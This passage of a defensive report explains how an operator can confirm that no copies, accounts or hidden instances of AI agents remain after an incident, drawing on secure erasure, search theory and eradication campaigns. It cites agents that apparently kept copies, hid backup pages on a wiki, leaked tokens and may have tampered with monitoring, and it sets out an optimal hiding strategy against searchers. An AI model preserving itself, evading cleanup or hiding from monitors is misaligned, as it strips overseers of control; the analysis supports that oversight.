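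Remote attestation lets one computer, the verifier, check what software another is running. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes the usual hardware method, which relies on a separate security chip. When the machine starts, a small piece of unchangeable code computes a hash of the firmware and stores it in the chip. The firmware does the same for the next program before starting it, and so on up to the core of the operating system. The verifier then compares the stored hashes with those of approved software. It would detect a malicious program loaded in this sequence, because an earlier program would have recorded the malicious program's hash before it could act.

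Cheap devices often have no such chip. Researchers have designed software checks for them, in which the verifier sends a random challenge and the device computes a checksum from the challenge and the contents of its memory. Perito and Tsudik cite several successful attacks on these checks. For example, malware could compress the legitimate software to make room for itself and still produce the right checksum.

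Hardware attestation can show that an inference server started with approved software, but not what is on its attached disks or who has been sending it queries. A server that passes could still be answering queries from an agent's unauthorised harness.

An integrity check that runs on the suspect machine is weaker still. Ivanti sells gateways through which employees connect to their company's network from outside, and it gave customers a tool that compares a gateway's files with a list of expected hashes. In February 2024, after a series of break-ins through these gateways, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies warned that the tool had missed compromises. CISA had found attackers' programs on gateways where the tool reported no mismatches, and signs that attackers had cleaned up to hide the intrusion. In a laboratory, CISA also found that an attacker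 might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset.

Ivanti replied that it knew of no real case in which an attacker had survived both its security updates and a factory reset, and it released an improved tool. Ivanti was right to distinguish laboratory results from real attacks, but customers could hardly rely on its statement because the tool for detecting such cases had just proved unreliable. In March 2025 CISA published an analysis of newer malware from an Ivanti gateway, which it named RESURGE. The malware could survive a restart and manipulate the integrity checks. CISA still recommended a factory reset for the highest confidence, using a clean image from outside the device for cloud and virtual gateways. It also told customers to reset credentials.

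### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik avoid the problem of detecting malware by leaving it no room. The verifier makes the device fill all its memory with random numbers and then prove that it still has them. They tested the idea on a small wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of writable memory. One run goes like this:

1. The verifier generates enough random numbers to fill the memory, keeps a copy and sends them to the device. A small routine in the device's read-only memory writes them over everything else. On the sensor this took about 59 seconds.
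2. The last part of the random data, at least 128 bits, serves as a key. The device uses it to compute a checksum of all the rest, which took between 28 and 95 seconds depending on the type of checksum.
3. The device returns the checksum. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy and compares the two.
4. If they match, the verifier sends the device fresh software.

If malware occupies 100 bytes, there is no room for 100 bytes of the random data. The malware can't compress the data to make room, because random data has no patterns to exploit. It also can't compute the checksum as the data arrives and then discard the data, because the key comes last. That would work with an ordinary hash, which needs no key. The malware could still guess the checksum, but if the checksum is 128 bits long, a guess would succeed about once in 2^128 attempts.

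In a simpler version, the device sends all the random numbers back, so the proof doesn't depend on the strength of a checksum, but the device has to transmit as much as it received. Another variation saves time at the end by sending the new software in encrypted form, which looks random to the device. The verifier releases the decryption key only after the device passes the test.

Perito and Tsudik also suggest a faster but less reliable spot check, in which the device computes the checksum over a random tenth of its memory, 512 blocks out of 5,120. They say this detects malware occupying 1 per cent of the blocks 99.94 per cent of the time. Their formula, 1 − (1 − 0.01)^512, gives 99.4 per cent, so the chance of a miss is about ten times what they state. Malware that fits into a single block would escape detection nine times out of ten.

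The full proof requires that the verifier know exactly how much memory the device has, and that nobody has added more or otherwise changed the hardware. The routine that runs the test has to be in memory that malware can't alter. The device must also have no outside help during the test, or it could store the random numbers on another machine and fetch them when needed. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio signals of any helper. Other researchers have since designed versions that time many quick questions and answers, which leaves the device no time to consult a distant helper. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) deals with an attacker on the connection between device and verifier. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) instead uses formally verified attestation to prove that a small device has carried out an update, a reset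 or an erasure.

A data-centre server is much harder to test than a sensor. Filling 100 terabytes of disk at 10 gigabytes a second would take just under three hours, which is tolerable. But the test also has to cover the spare capacity inside the server's drives and the memory of its small processors. The operator would also have to disconnect the server from every other machine.

Even a perfect result clears only the device being tested. The verifier can't send random numbers to a machine it doesn't know about, and a server that had already sent a copy of the weights elsewhere would still pass. If a third party holds the machine and won't allow the test, the operator may have to settle for a sworn statement of deletion.

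### Keeping the evidence

Most of these measures destroy evidence. Reinstalling a machine erases the files that show what an agent did, and shutting one down erases whatever was only in memory. If the operator deletes the last copy of the model, investigators can no longer run it to see whether the behaviour recurs. They also lose the original they would compare with a suspicious file or an unknown service.

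The operator may not be free to delete surviving copies. Under the draft NIST guidance, organisations should consult their records staff before wiping anything, and US federal agencies may destroy official records only through a legal procedure. Companies generally have to preserve relevant material once they expect a lawsuit, such as the one California filed against OpenAI in November.

Operators usually disconnect a compromised machine, copy its memory and disks, record hashes of the copies so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and then wipe the machine. The copying takes time, and whatever the incident left on the machine stays there in the meantime. OpenAI followed roughly this order with the outside storage account in July.

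Quarantine is meant to preserve the model itself for investigators while preventing any other use of it. The operator keeps one copy in restricted storage, encrypted under a new key, and deletes the others. To strengthen the quarantine, the operator can give the file and the key to different people, keep the storage away from any chips that could run the model, log every read, and set a date for deciding whether the copy is still needed. The main weakness is that investigators learn most by running the model, which requires decrypting it each time. They can reduce the risk by using a machine with no network connection and wiping it afterwards.

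Preserved notes also need to be quarantined, and their quarantine is easier to break by accident because the AI agents that investigators use to read transcripts may come across passwords and working methods that one agent wrote for another. The operator should first revoke the passwords and block the reading agents from the systems that the notes describe.

An operator that no longer needs the model can destroy the quarantine key. This makes the file and every encrypted backup of it unreadable, but not a decrypted copy that an investigator made for an experiment and forgot to delete.

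## What a search that finds nothing shows

Operators often report that they searched their systems and found no evidence of anything further. OpenAI's technical report contains several such statements. In May, for example, agents used six leaked Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on that site, and OpenAI writes that it has no evidence linking this to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July. Such a statement gives strong reassurance if the search would almost certainly have found any evidence that existed, but very little otherwise.

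OpenAI also says that it has reviewed millions of past runs and, with hindsight, improved its recall of the kinds of behaviour it saw in July. Recall, the share of real cases that a search finds, is the right thing to improve, but OpenAI gives no figure for it. In a search for residue, the equivalent is the detection probability, the chance that a sweep (one complete pass over a defined set of systems or records) finds a piece of residue that is there.

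### From empty sweeps to a probability

Suppose something remains after one incident in ten, and a sweep finds it 80 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 incidents, nothing remains in 900, so every sweep of those comes back empty. Something remains in the other 100, and the first sweep misses it in 20. If each later sweep also has an 80 per cent chance of finding what the earlier ones missed, the second leaves 4 missed cases and the third leaves 0.8 on average. Three sweeps therefore all come back empty in 900.8 incidents, and something remains in 0.8 of those, or about 0.09 per cent.

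In general, the chance that residue remains after *n* empty sweeps is

*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *d*)^*n*]

where *p* is the prior probability (the chance that something remained before the search began) and *d* is the detection probability. The top line is the chance that something remained and every sweep missed it. The bottom line adds the chance that there was nothing to find. With *p* at 10 per cent and *d* at 80 per cent, one empty sweep leaves a risk of 2.2 per cent and two leave 0.44 per cent.

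Conservation managers have used this calculation for years, because they face the same problem after trying to rid an island of rats. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two identical islands, one fully covered with poisoned bait and the other baited with large gaps. Managers then search both islands equally hard and find no rats. They should be more confident that the fully baited island is free of rats, because the rats there were more likely to be gone before the search started. Likewise, a sweep that finds no copies of an AI is stronger evidence that none remain after a complete rebuild than after the deletion of a few suspicious accounts.

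Ramsey and colleagues also warn against inferring overall success from local successes. If managers clear ten zones, each with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all ten are clear is only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). An operator clearing ten clusters has the same problem, so it needs a much stricter standard for each cluster than it wants for the whole company.

### Misses that repeat

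The figure of 0.09 per cent holds only if each sweep has a fresh chance of finding what the previous one missed, and often it doesn't. For example, a search for matching file hashes will miss a compressed copy of the weights however many times operators run it.

Suppose that a fifth of possible copies are invisible to every sweep, and that each sweep finds the others 80 per cent of the time. In the 1,000 imaginary incidents, 20 of the 100 leftover copies are invisible. Three sweeps reduce the other 80 to 0.64 but leave the 20 in place. The chance that a copy remains after three sweeps find nothing is then 20.64 out of 920.64, or about 2.2 per cent, some 25 times the earlier figure. Even an unlimited number of sweeps would leave 20 out of 920, or about 2.17 per cent.

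A fourth identical sweep would therefore lower the risk only slightly, from 2.24 to 2.19 per cent. Running a different kind of search instead would lower it to 1.13 per cent, even if that search found only half of the copies present, as long as it worked equally well on those the other sweeps can't see.

One real example is the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. For 31 days, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches of other areas in 2009 and 2010 also found nothing. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck probably was, taking all the failed searches into account, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

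Stone and colleagues estimated that a ship passing close enough had a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon, and that each beacon had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92 per cent. If they always survived or failed together, it was 72 per cent, because the second beacon was then little use as a backup. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the second possibility and settled on 77 per cent.

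The searchers looking for Air France Flight 447 still weren't sure that its beacons had worked, so they also drew up a map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map, in water that the listening ships had thoroughly covered. Sonar, which doesn't need a beacon, found it in April 2011 after a week's search. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the covered area as cleared.

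No amount of repeated listening will find a silent beacon, or a dormant copy of a model.

An empty search is also evidence about the search method. In the figures for beacons that work or fail together, the ships had a 28 per cent chance of hearing nothing if the wreck was in the covered area, and dead beacons account for 20 of those 28 points. In that case, hearing nothing would have made it about 71 per cent likely that the beacons were dead. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says it would have been better to estimate the wreck's position and the beacons' failure together than to supply two separate maps. Similarly, if agents may have tampered with a monitoring tool, an operator could include a broken tool among the possible explanations when it detects nothing.

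### Measuring the detection probability

Operators rarely know how good their sweeps are, but they can test them. Someone outside the search team plants harmless items that resemble real residue: an account with no permissions, a key that grants no access, a scheduled job that does nothing, or a harmless model's weights under a misleading name. The searchers don't know how many items there are or where they are. After the sweep, the operator counts how many the searchers found, then removes all the planted items.

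If the searchers find 16 of 20 items, the best estimate of *d* is 80 per cent. With only 20 items, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 56 to 94 per cent. In the earlier example with independent sweeps, that uncertainty alone would put the remaining risk after three sweeps between 0.002 and 0.9 per cent.

If a sweep finds 16 of 20 known items, running it again on the same 20 helps show why it missed the other four. If each item has an 80 per cent chance of being found in each sweep, the second sweep should find most of those four. If it misses the same four, the method probably can't detect them, and the operator needs a different one. A single sweep can't distinguish these cases, because both give 16 out of 20.

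Planted items can also make a search look better than it is. The people who plant them tend to think of the same hiding places as the people who search, and they can't plant a kind of residue that nobody has imagined. Searchers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Real leftovers can behave differently from planted ones, a problem familiar to biologists.

*Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* (Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the brown treesnake, which has wiped out most of the native forest birds on the Pacific island of Guam. In 2014 a trap caught one on Rota, an island with no known snakes. A team searched for others, found none, and had to decide whether that was evidence that there were no more. To estimate its chance of spotting a snake, the team used results from a fenced area on Guam that held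 117 known, marked snakes. Searchers there had a 7 per cent chance of seeing any particular snake in a standard night's search of about 6 kilometres.

Yackel Adams and colleagues halved this figure for Rota, because snakes on a new island would have plenty to eat and would move around less. This was a sensible judgement. Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance in the Air France search, capping their estimates of sensor performance at 90 per cent because makers and operators tend to be optimistic. They also gave a 70 per cent chance that most of the early search for floating debris had been useless for reasons they didn't know.

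The Rota team searched 639 kilometres and found no snakes. If there had been 25 snakes per square kilometre, the team would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With one snake per square kilometre, the chance was only 17 per cent. The result was therefore strong evidence against an established population but weak evidence against a lone survivor. An operator should likewise report how many leftover copies or accounts there would have to be for its sweep to probably find one, because a sweep that would almost certainly catch at least one of fifty hidden accounts may easily miss a single remaining account.

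An operator who has a second record of events can test a search on real traces instead of planted ones, as the METR and Redwood Research investigators did with the agents' message board.

### Random samples and the rule of three

Sometimes there is too much to search, so the operator inspects a random sample. If it finds nothing in *n* items, then by the rule of three the true share of bad items is probably no higher than about 3/*n*. The rule works because, if a share *f* of the items is bad, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is roughly 3/*n*. The approximation is good for samples of more than about 30.

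Inspecting a random sample of machines can help rule out widespread compromise, but it is a poor way to rule out a single copy. Suppose an operator has 30,000 machines, picks 300 at random and finds all of them clean. It can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of its machines are compromised, but that could still be about 300 machines. If exactly one machine is compromised, the operator has to inspect 28,500 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

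The rate in Anthropic's July review was one affected run in 23,500. At that rate, an operator sampling from a much larger pool would need to inspect about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected run.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break:

- The sample has to be random. Machines that happen to be convenient to inspect may be the best-maintained ones.
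- The items have to be independent. If one infected image was used to build a hundred machines, inspecting all hundred is closer to one observation than to a hundred.
- The inspection has to work. If it detects only 80 per cent of compromised machines, the limit in the example rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent, and if it can't detect them at all, the sample means nothing.

The rule of three applies to planted tests too. If searchers find all 20 test items, they could still be missing up to about 15 per cent of similar items. Very strong claims of containment are therefore nearly impossible to support. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?*, which asked OpenAI to show that no copy of its model had escaped, points out that other safety-critical industries demand failure rates like one in a million. An operator that starts with a 10 per cent probability that a copy exists could reach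 that level with eight independent sweeps, each with an 80 per cent chance of finding it. But it would also have to know that no more than about nine in a million possible copies were invisible to all eight. To show that with planted items, it would have to plant some 330,000 and find every one.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

When searchers are still finding things, the overlap between what two teams find gives a rough idea of how much is left. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch are already marked.

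Say that one team finds 30 footholds and another, working separately, finds 25, and that 20 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's 30. If it also found two thirds of all the footholds, then its 25 are two thirds of the total, which makes about 37. The Chapman estimator is a version of this calculation that corrects for small numbers:

(30 + 1) × (25 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 37

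Together the teams found 35 different footholds (30 + 25 − 20), so they probably missed about two. The estimate is quite uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold, and the total could plausibly be as high as 41.

The estimate's main assumption is that the teams' misses are unrelated. If neither team looks for stolen keys, the estimate leaves out all of them. The estimate is also too low if some footholds are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 60 footholds, 30 easy to find and 30 hard. Each team finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, for a total of 30. About 25 of these will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. Together the teams have found 35 footholds, and the estimate of the total is 36. They would probably conclude that they had almost finished, although 25 footholds would still be in place.

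Sharing leads increases the overlap between the teams' findings, which makes the estimate more likely to be too low. If the teams divide the work, so that one checks accounts and the other checks storage, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. It is best to give both teams the whole problem but different tools and records, and to keep their lists apart until both have finished. Deleting anything before then would prevent the second team from finding it. The method fails if both teams find nothing, because the formula then gives zero however good or bad the search was.

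### Where to look next

An operator also has to decide how to divide its search effort. Search theory grew out of this problem in the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues studied how the US Navy should hunt for submarines. Koopman later published the theory in a series of papers, and Lawrence Stone, who led the Air France analysis, wrote a standard book on it. Stone and colleagues divide the search area into cells. Each cell has a probability of containing the object and a function that gives the chance of finding it there after a given number of hours of searching. The best plan divides the hours among the cells to give the highest total chance of finding the object.

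*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) credits David Blackwell with a simple rule for choosing where to search next when each search of a place takes a fixed time. For each place, the searcher multiplies the current chance that the object is there by the chance that one search would find it if it is there, then divides by the time the search takes. The searcher picks the place with the highest result, and updates the probabilities after every empty search.

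Suppose something remains in exactly one of three places. The figures are invented.

| Place | Chance that it is here | Chance that one search finds it | Days per search | Chance of a find per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research storage | 50% | 80% | 2 | 20% |
| Rebuilt cluster | 30% | 50% | 1 | 15% |
| An outside company's servers | 20% | 40% | 4 | 2% |

The operator searches research storage first. If it finds nothing, the chance that the residue is there falls from 50 to about 17 per cent, and the chance that it is in the cluster rises to 50 per cent. Following the rule, the operator then searches the cluster twice, storage again, and the cluster a third time. It turns to the outside company only after seven days, when there is a 78 per cent chance that the residue is with that company.

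The long wait is reasonable because searches of the outside company are slow and not very effective. But as searches of the easy places find nothing, it becomes more likely that a remaining copy, if there is one, is in a place that is hard to search. An operator that stops after seven days has therefore not searched the most likely place. The schedule also assumes that repeated searches of the cluster are independent. If they tend to miss the same things, the operator should move on to other places sooner.

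### When something is hiding on purpose

Blackwell's rule suits a forgotten checkpoint, which stays where it is and was not deliberately hidden. An agent that wanted to preserve a copy could put it where the operator was least likely to look. This case is modeled by search games, in which one player hides an object, the other searches for it, and the hider tries to make the search last as long as possible. Lidbetter traces these games to work in the 1960s, and a 2003 book by Steve Alpern and Shmuel Gal covers much of the theory.

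A natural strategy for the hider is to choose each place with a probability proportional to its search time divided by the chance of detection there. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) explains that slow searches and poor detection both favour the hider. In the example above, the hider would choose the outside company 69 per cent of the time, research storage 17 per cent and the cluster 14 per cent. The searcher then has the same chance of finding the hider per unit of search time, wherever they look first. Lidbetter shows that this strategy is optimal when the detection probability is the same everywhere, but not always when it varies.

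The operator's best strategy is to search unpredictably. Suppose there are ten places to search, each takes a day, and a search always finds a copy that is there. If the operator always uses the same order, an agent that knows the order can hide in the last place and avoid being found until the tenth day. Agents on the German wiki did something similar with their backup pages. If the operator starts at a random place and keeps cycling through the list from there, it takes 5.5 days on average to find the copy, wherever it is. The average rises to 8 days if each search has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a copy that is there, and to 15.5 days if the chance is 50 per cent.

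These models assume that the hidden object stays put, but an agent that is still running could move a copy into a place the operator has just cleared. It is therefore safer to block changes during a sweep or to search all the connected places at once. Finding one copy usually gives some idea of where to look for others, but *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017) conjectures that, under the best hiding strategy, the searcher learns nothing about the hider's plan as the search goes on.

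The weight an operator should give to deliberate hiding depends on the incident. If the agents showed little interest in hiding from people, as in OpenAI's case, the operator could put most of its effort into finding ordinary leftovers and reserve some for random checks of places that are slow and unpleasant to search, which a tired team is likely to skip.

### Choosing a prior

Every probability in this kind of calculation depends on *p*, the chance that something remained before the search, and nobody has a good estimate of *p* for an AI incident. Ramsey and colleagues list three ways to estimate it: expert opinion, the results of similar clean-ups, and computer models of how well the clean-up should have worked. Island conservationists can draw on a database of more than 1,550 eradication attempts, of which 1,081 succeeded. AI developers have only a handful of incidents to draw on, and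 the public accounts of them are incomplete.

OpenAI's clean-up provides two cases. The shutdown reported on July 23 missed a checkpoint, and the July 6 rebuild may also have missed something. Laplace's rule for very small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. If only July 23 counts as a miss, the rule gives a prior probability of 50 per cent that something remains. If both count, it gives 75 per cent. With two cases, these figures are mostly assumption, but they suggest that 10 per cent would be an optimistic prior for any kind of residue remaining after an operator's first announcement.

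It makes more sense to set a separate prior for each kind of residue. A forgotten checkpoint is an ordinary bookkeeping error, so its prior should be fairly high. A stolen copy of the weights can exist only if an agent had some reason to make it, reached the files, moved them out and found somewhere to keep them. The operator can estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before it, and multiply the estimates. Other people can then at least see which estimates they disagree with. But multiplying four guesses can easily produce a reassuringly small number, and an agent skilled enough for one step is probably better than average at the others.

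Stone and colleagues faced a similar lack of data. They had nine earlier accidents in which a plane lost control at cruising altitude, a calculation of how bodies had drifted, and the fact that the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. They turned these into three maps and combined them with weights of 35, 30 and 35 per cent, which they chose after talking to the investigators. They later thought they should have combined the drift calculation with the others differently. The method still produced a useful search plan, partly because it ruled out so little, and later evidence can correct any prior probability except zero.

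People who start with different odds that a copy remains can still agree on the factor by which a search that finds nothing reduces those odds. If three independent sweeps, each with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a copy, find nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 125. If a fifth of possible copies are invisible to all three sweeps, the factor is only about 5.

| Prior | After three independent sweeps | If a fifth of copies are invisible |
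|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 17% |

If the operator wants the remaining risk below 1 per cent, three independent sweeps are enough for anyone whose prior is below about 56 per cent, which probably includes most people. With the blind spot, three sweeps are enough only for someone whose prior is below about 5 per cent.

*Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication of an invasive ant* applied this approach to a campaign against Argentine ants. It repeated the calculation with several priors, and the probability that the ants were gone was 94.3 per cent with one prior and above 95 per cent with all the others. The choice of prior hardly mattered because the search had been so extensive. If an operator's conclusion depends heavily on which reasonable prior it uses, a different kind of search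 will help more than arguing further about the prior.

*…but have the weights left the server?* calls an escaped copy not "all that likely" but argues that the public may demand proof however unlikely it is. People are entitled to ask for that, but the likelihood still affects how much searching should satisfy them. An operator that chooses its own prior has an obvious reason to choose a low one, so it should write down the figure and the reasons for it before the first sweep. Otherwise it may lower the prior because the early searches found nothing, and then count those same searches again in the formula.

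## How the returns fall as a clean-up nears its end

The first searches of a clean-up usually find the most, and later ones find less for the same effort. Researchers have measured this decline for computer worms, feral animals and infectious diseases. In some of these clean-ups the last few targets took a third of the money, and in others they were still there when the campaign ended. An operator that has found most of the copies and hidden instances can use these cases to estimate how much effort further searching may take, provided it allows for the ways AI systems differ from worms, animals and diseases.

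### Conficker, six years on

Conficker is a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact a changing list of web domains for new instructions. Security companies, researchers and domain registries took over those domains and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that only records which computers contact it. The worm's makers lost control of most of the infected computers and eventually abandoned them, but the worm remained on the computers.

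*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly infections disappeared in 62 countries. The logs record internet addresses, and one computer can use many of them. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have greatly overstated the number of infected computers in Germany. The paper therefore counted addresses per hour. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell in each country.

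In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The annual decline was 37 per cent in the median country, about 23 per cent in the slowest ones and over 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years.

When infections fall by a constant percentage, fewer are removed each year. If a million infections fall by 37 per cent a year, 370,000 disappear in the first year and fewer than 6,000 in the tenth, and it takes about 30 years to get down to the last one. But Conficker's percentage didn't drop noticeably, as it would have done if the remaining computers had been getting harder to clean. Their owners were apparently already slower than average to replace their computers, since in many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected.

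Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national programmes in which internet providers warned customers about infections and helped them clean up. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect when they compared how fast infections declined in countries with and without a programme. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010.

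Providers may have ignored the Conficker infections because the worm had become harmless without its makers. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, since an infected computer was probably vulnerable to other malware too. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker logs, although the overlap was only 6 per cent when they compared the logs day by day.

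An AI operator should do much better than this inside its own network, because it can order every machine rebuilt. Conficker is a better comparison for material on strangers' computers, whose owners may not know or care it is there. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and that others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Some owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package may have been no more attentive.

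### Removal by court order

Authorities can sometimes remove malware without waiting for the computer's owner to act. PlugX is a program that gives hackers remote control of a computer, and one version is a worm that copies itself onto flash drives. In September 2023 researchers at the French security company Sekoia acquired the internet address of one of the worm's control servers for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses were contacting the server every day. The researchers also found that a single reply from the server could make the worm delete itself.

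The FBI tested Sekoia's commands and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last expired, on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 other countries asked for the sinkhole's logs, 22 showed interest in removing the worm remotely, and ten did so. In that campaign, the server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address. Some of the repetition may come from offices where many computers share an address, and some from reinfected computers.

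The self-delete command cleans the computer but leaves any infected flash drive infected. Sekoia wrote a second program that also cleans the drive, but only if the drive is plugged in when the program runs. Aimé and Meslay call this method very intrusive because it rearranges the owner's files. Neither method can reach an offline computer, and this version of PlugX used flash drives to get into networks with no internet connection. Sekoia also controlled only one of the four known control servers.

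The American figure is the number of removals, and the Justice Department doesn't estimate how many infected computers remained. We therefore can't use the figure to measure how returns fell during the operation.

Defenders could remove PlugX remotely because infected computers kept contacting a server that the defenders controlled. Similarly, an operator can cut off a stray harness that queries the operator's inference service. A dormant copy of the weights contacts no server, so the operator can't reach it this way, just as the defenders couldn't reach an infected flash drive in a drawer.

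### The last thousand goats

The best figures on the cost of finishing a clean-up come from Santiago Island in the Galápagos, where feral goats were destroying the vegetation. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) reports that hunters removed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years for about $6.1 million, and that the last 1,000 cost $2.0 million to remove.

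The last thousand goats, slightly over 1 per cent of the total, took a year and a half to remove and accounted for a third of the spending. They cost an average of about $2,000 each, compared with about $52 for each of the others. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, plot the cost of removing each additional goat over the campaign. Most cost between $10 and $100, but the final ones cost over $10,000 each.

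Hunters on foot with dogs killed 83 per cent of the goats. To find the stragglers, the team used "Judas goats", which wear radio collars and lead hunters to other goats because goats seek company. Continuing to hunt in the original way would probably have cost more. On the larger island of Isabela, the team released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times in 465 days. Hunters shot 3,439 feral goats found with them. Operators can use decoys, such as a monitored credential, in a roughly similar way, but a decoy only attracts something that is still active.

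After the last goat was dead, Cruz and colleagues spent another $467,064 on monitoring to confirm that none remained. Earlier, on nearby Pinta Island, hunters reported killing 41,390 goats between 1971 and 1979, more than half of them in 1972. Managers declared the island free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990, and were wrong both times. Campbell, Donlan and colleagues (2004), in *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador*, attribute these mistakes to a lack of monitoring, not a lack of money. Managers took the hunters' word that no goats were left, even though hunters had shot goats on the last trip before each declaration. Hunting effort also fell as goats became rare, when it should have risen.

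A new campaign in 1999 killed the last 65 within a few months. The team spent 83 days hunting and observing during the kill, then 216 days over the next four years checking that none were left. Confirmation can take longer than these day counts suggest, because someone has to wait for signs to appear. On Australia's Kangaroo Island, a programme spent four years and $7.5 million killing feral pigs, then searched high-risk areas for two more years. It found none, according to ConservationBytes' *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), written by a member of the programme's advisory committee.

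Goats can also reappear after a complete eradication if people bring in new ones. In October 2003 searchers found a single male on Pinta with brown markings, whereas the original herd had been black and white. Fishermen had almost certainly put it there. On Santiago, six goats reappeared in 2009, three years after the island was declared clear, and removing them and monitoring since 2008 cost $32,393. An operator that finds agents active again after a clean-up also has to work out whether they survived or were reintroduced, but without a physical sign such as coat colour to help.

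The cost figures don't transfer directly to AI. The team knew its search ended at the island's coastline, but an operator may not know which outside systems its agents reached. Repeating a scan, though, costs little once someone has written it. An operator's costs are more likely to rise when it has run all its scans and has to investigate odd results by hand or ask other companies to look.

### Smallpox and polio

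The World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977. WHO required at least two years of surveillance without a case before accepting that a country was free of smallpox. A commission certified the whole world free of the disease in December 1979.

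Polio has been much more persistent. When the global campaign started in 1988, the disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. By 2000, the original target date, cases caused by the wild virus had fallen by more than 99 per cent. In 2021 there were 6, but in 2024 there were 99, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A WHO region can be certified free of the wild virus only after at least three years without detecting it.

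The longer wait makes sense because polio is harder to detect. Nearly everyone with smallpox developed a rash that a neighbour could recognise, but only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. If the infections are independent, there is about a 61 per cent chance that a chain of 100 will paralyse nobody. Health workers therefore test sewage as well as looking for patients.

A long period without detected cases can be misleading. Nigeria recorded no wild polio for about two years after July 2014, and WHO took the country off its list of places where the virus was endemic. In August 2016 new cases appeared in Borno, a state where fighting had kept health workers out of many areas. The virus was most closely related to a strain last seen in Borno in 2011, so it had probably circulated there undetected for about five years.

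A long period without new cases is useful evidence that a virus has died out in a population, because the virus has to keep infecting people to survive. The same reasoning works for an AI instance that must keep using chips or sending queries, but not for a stored file, which can remain unused indefinitely.

The smallpox virus also remained in laboratory samples. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Countries later agreed to keep the remaining stocks in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Virus from two of them could still grow. The two-year search for patients was the right way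 to establish that smallpox had stopped spreading, but it could not have found those vials.

### Why the finds become rarer

Returns fall partly because people start where targets are plentiful and access is easy, which leaves the places that are slower to search. An operator will normally scan its own clusters before it asks a foreign hosting company for logs.

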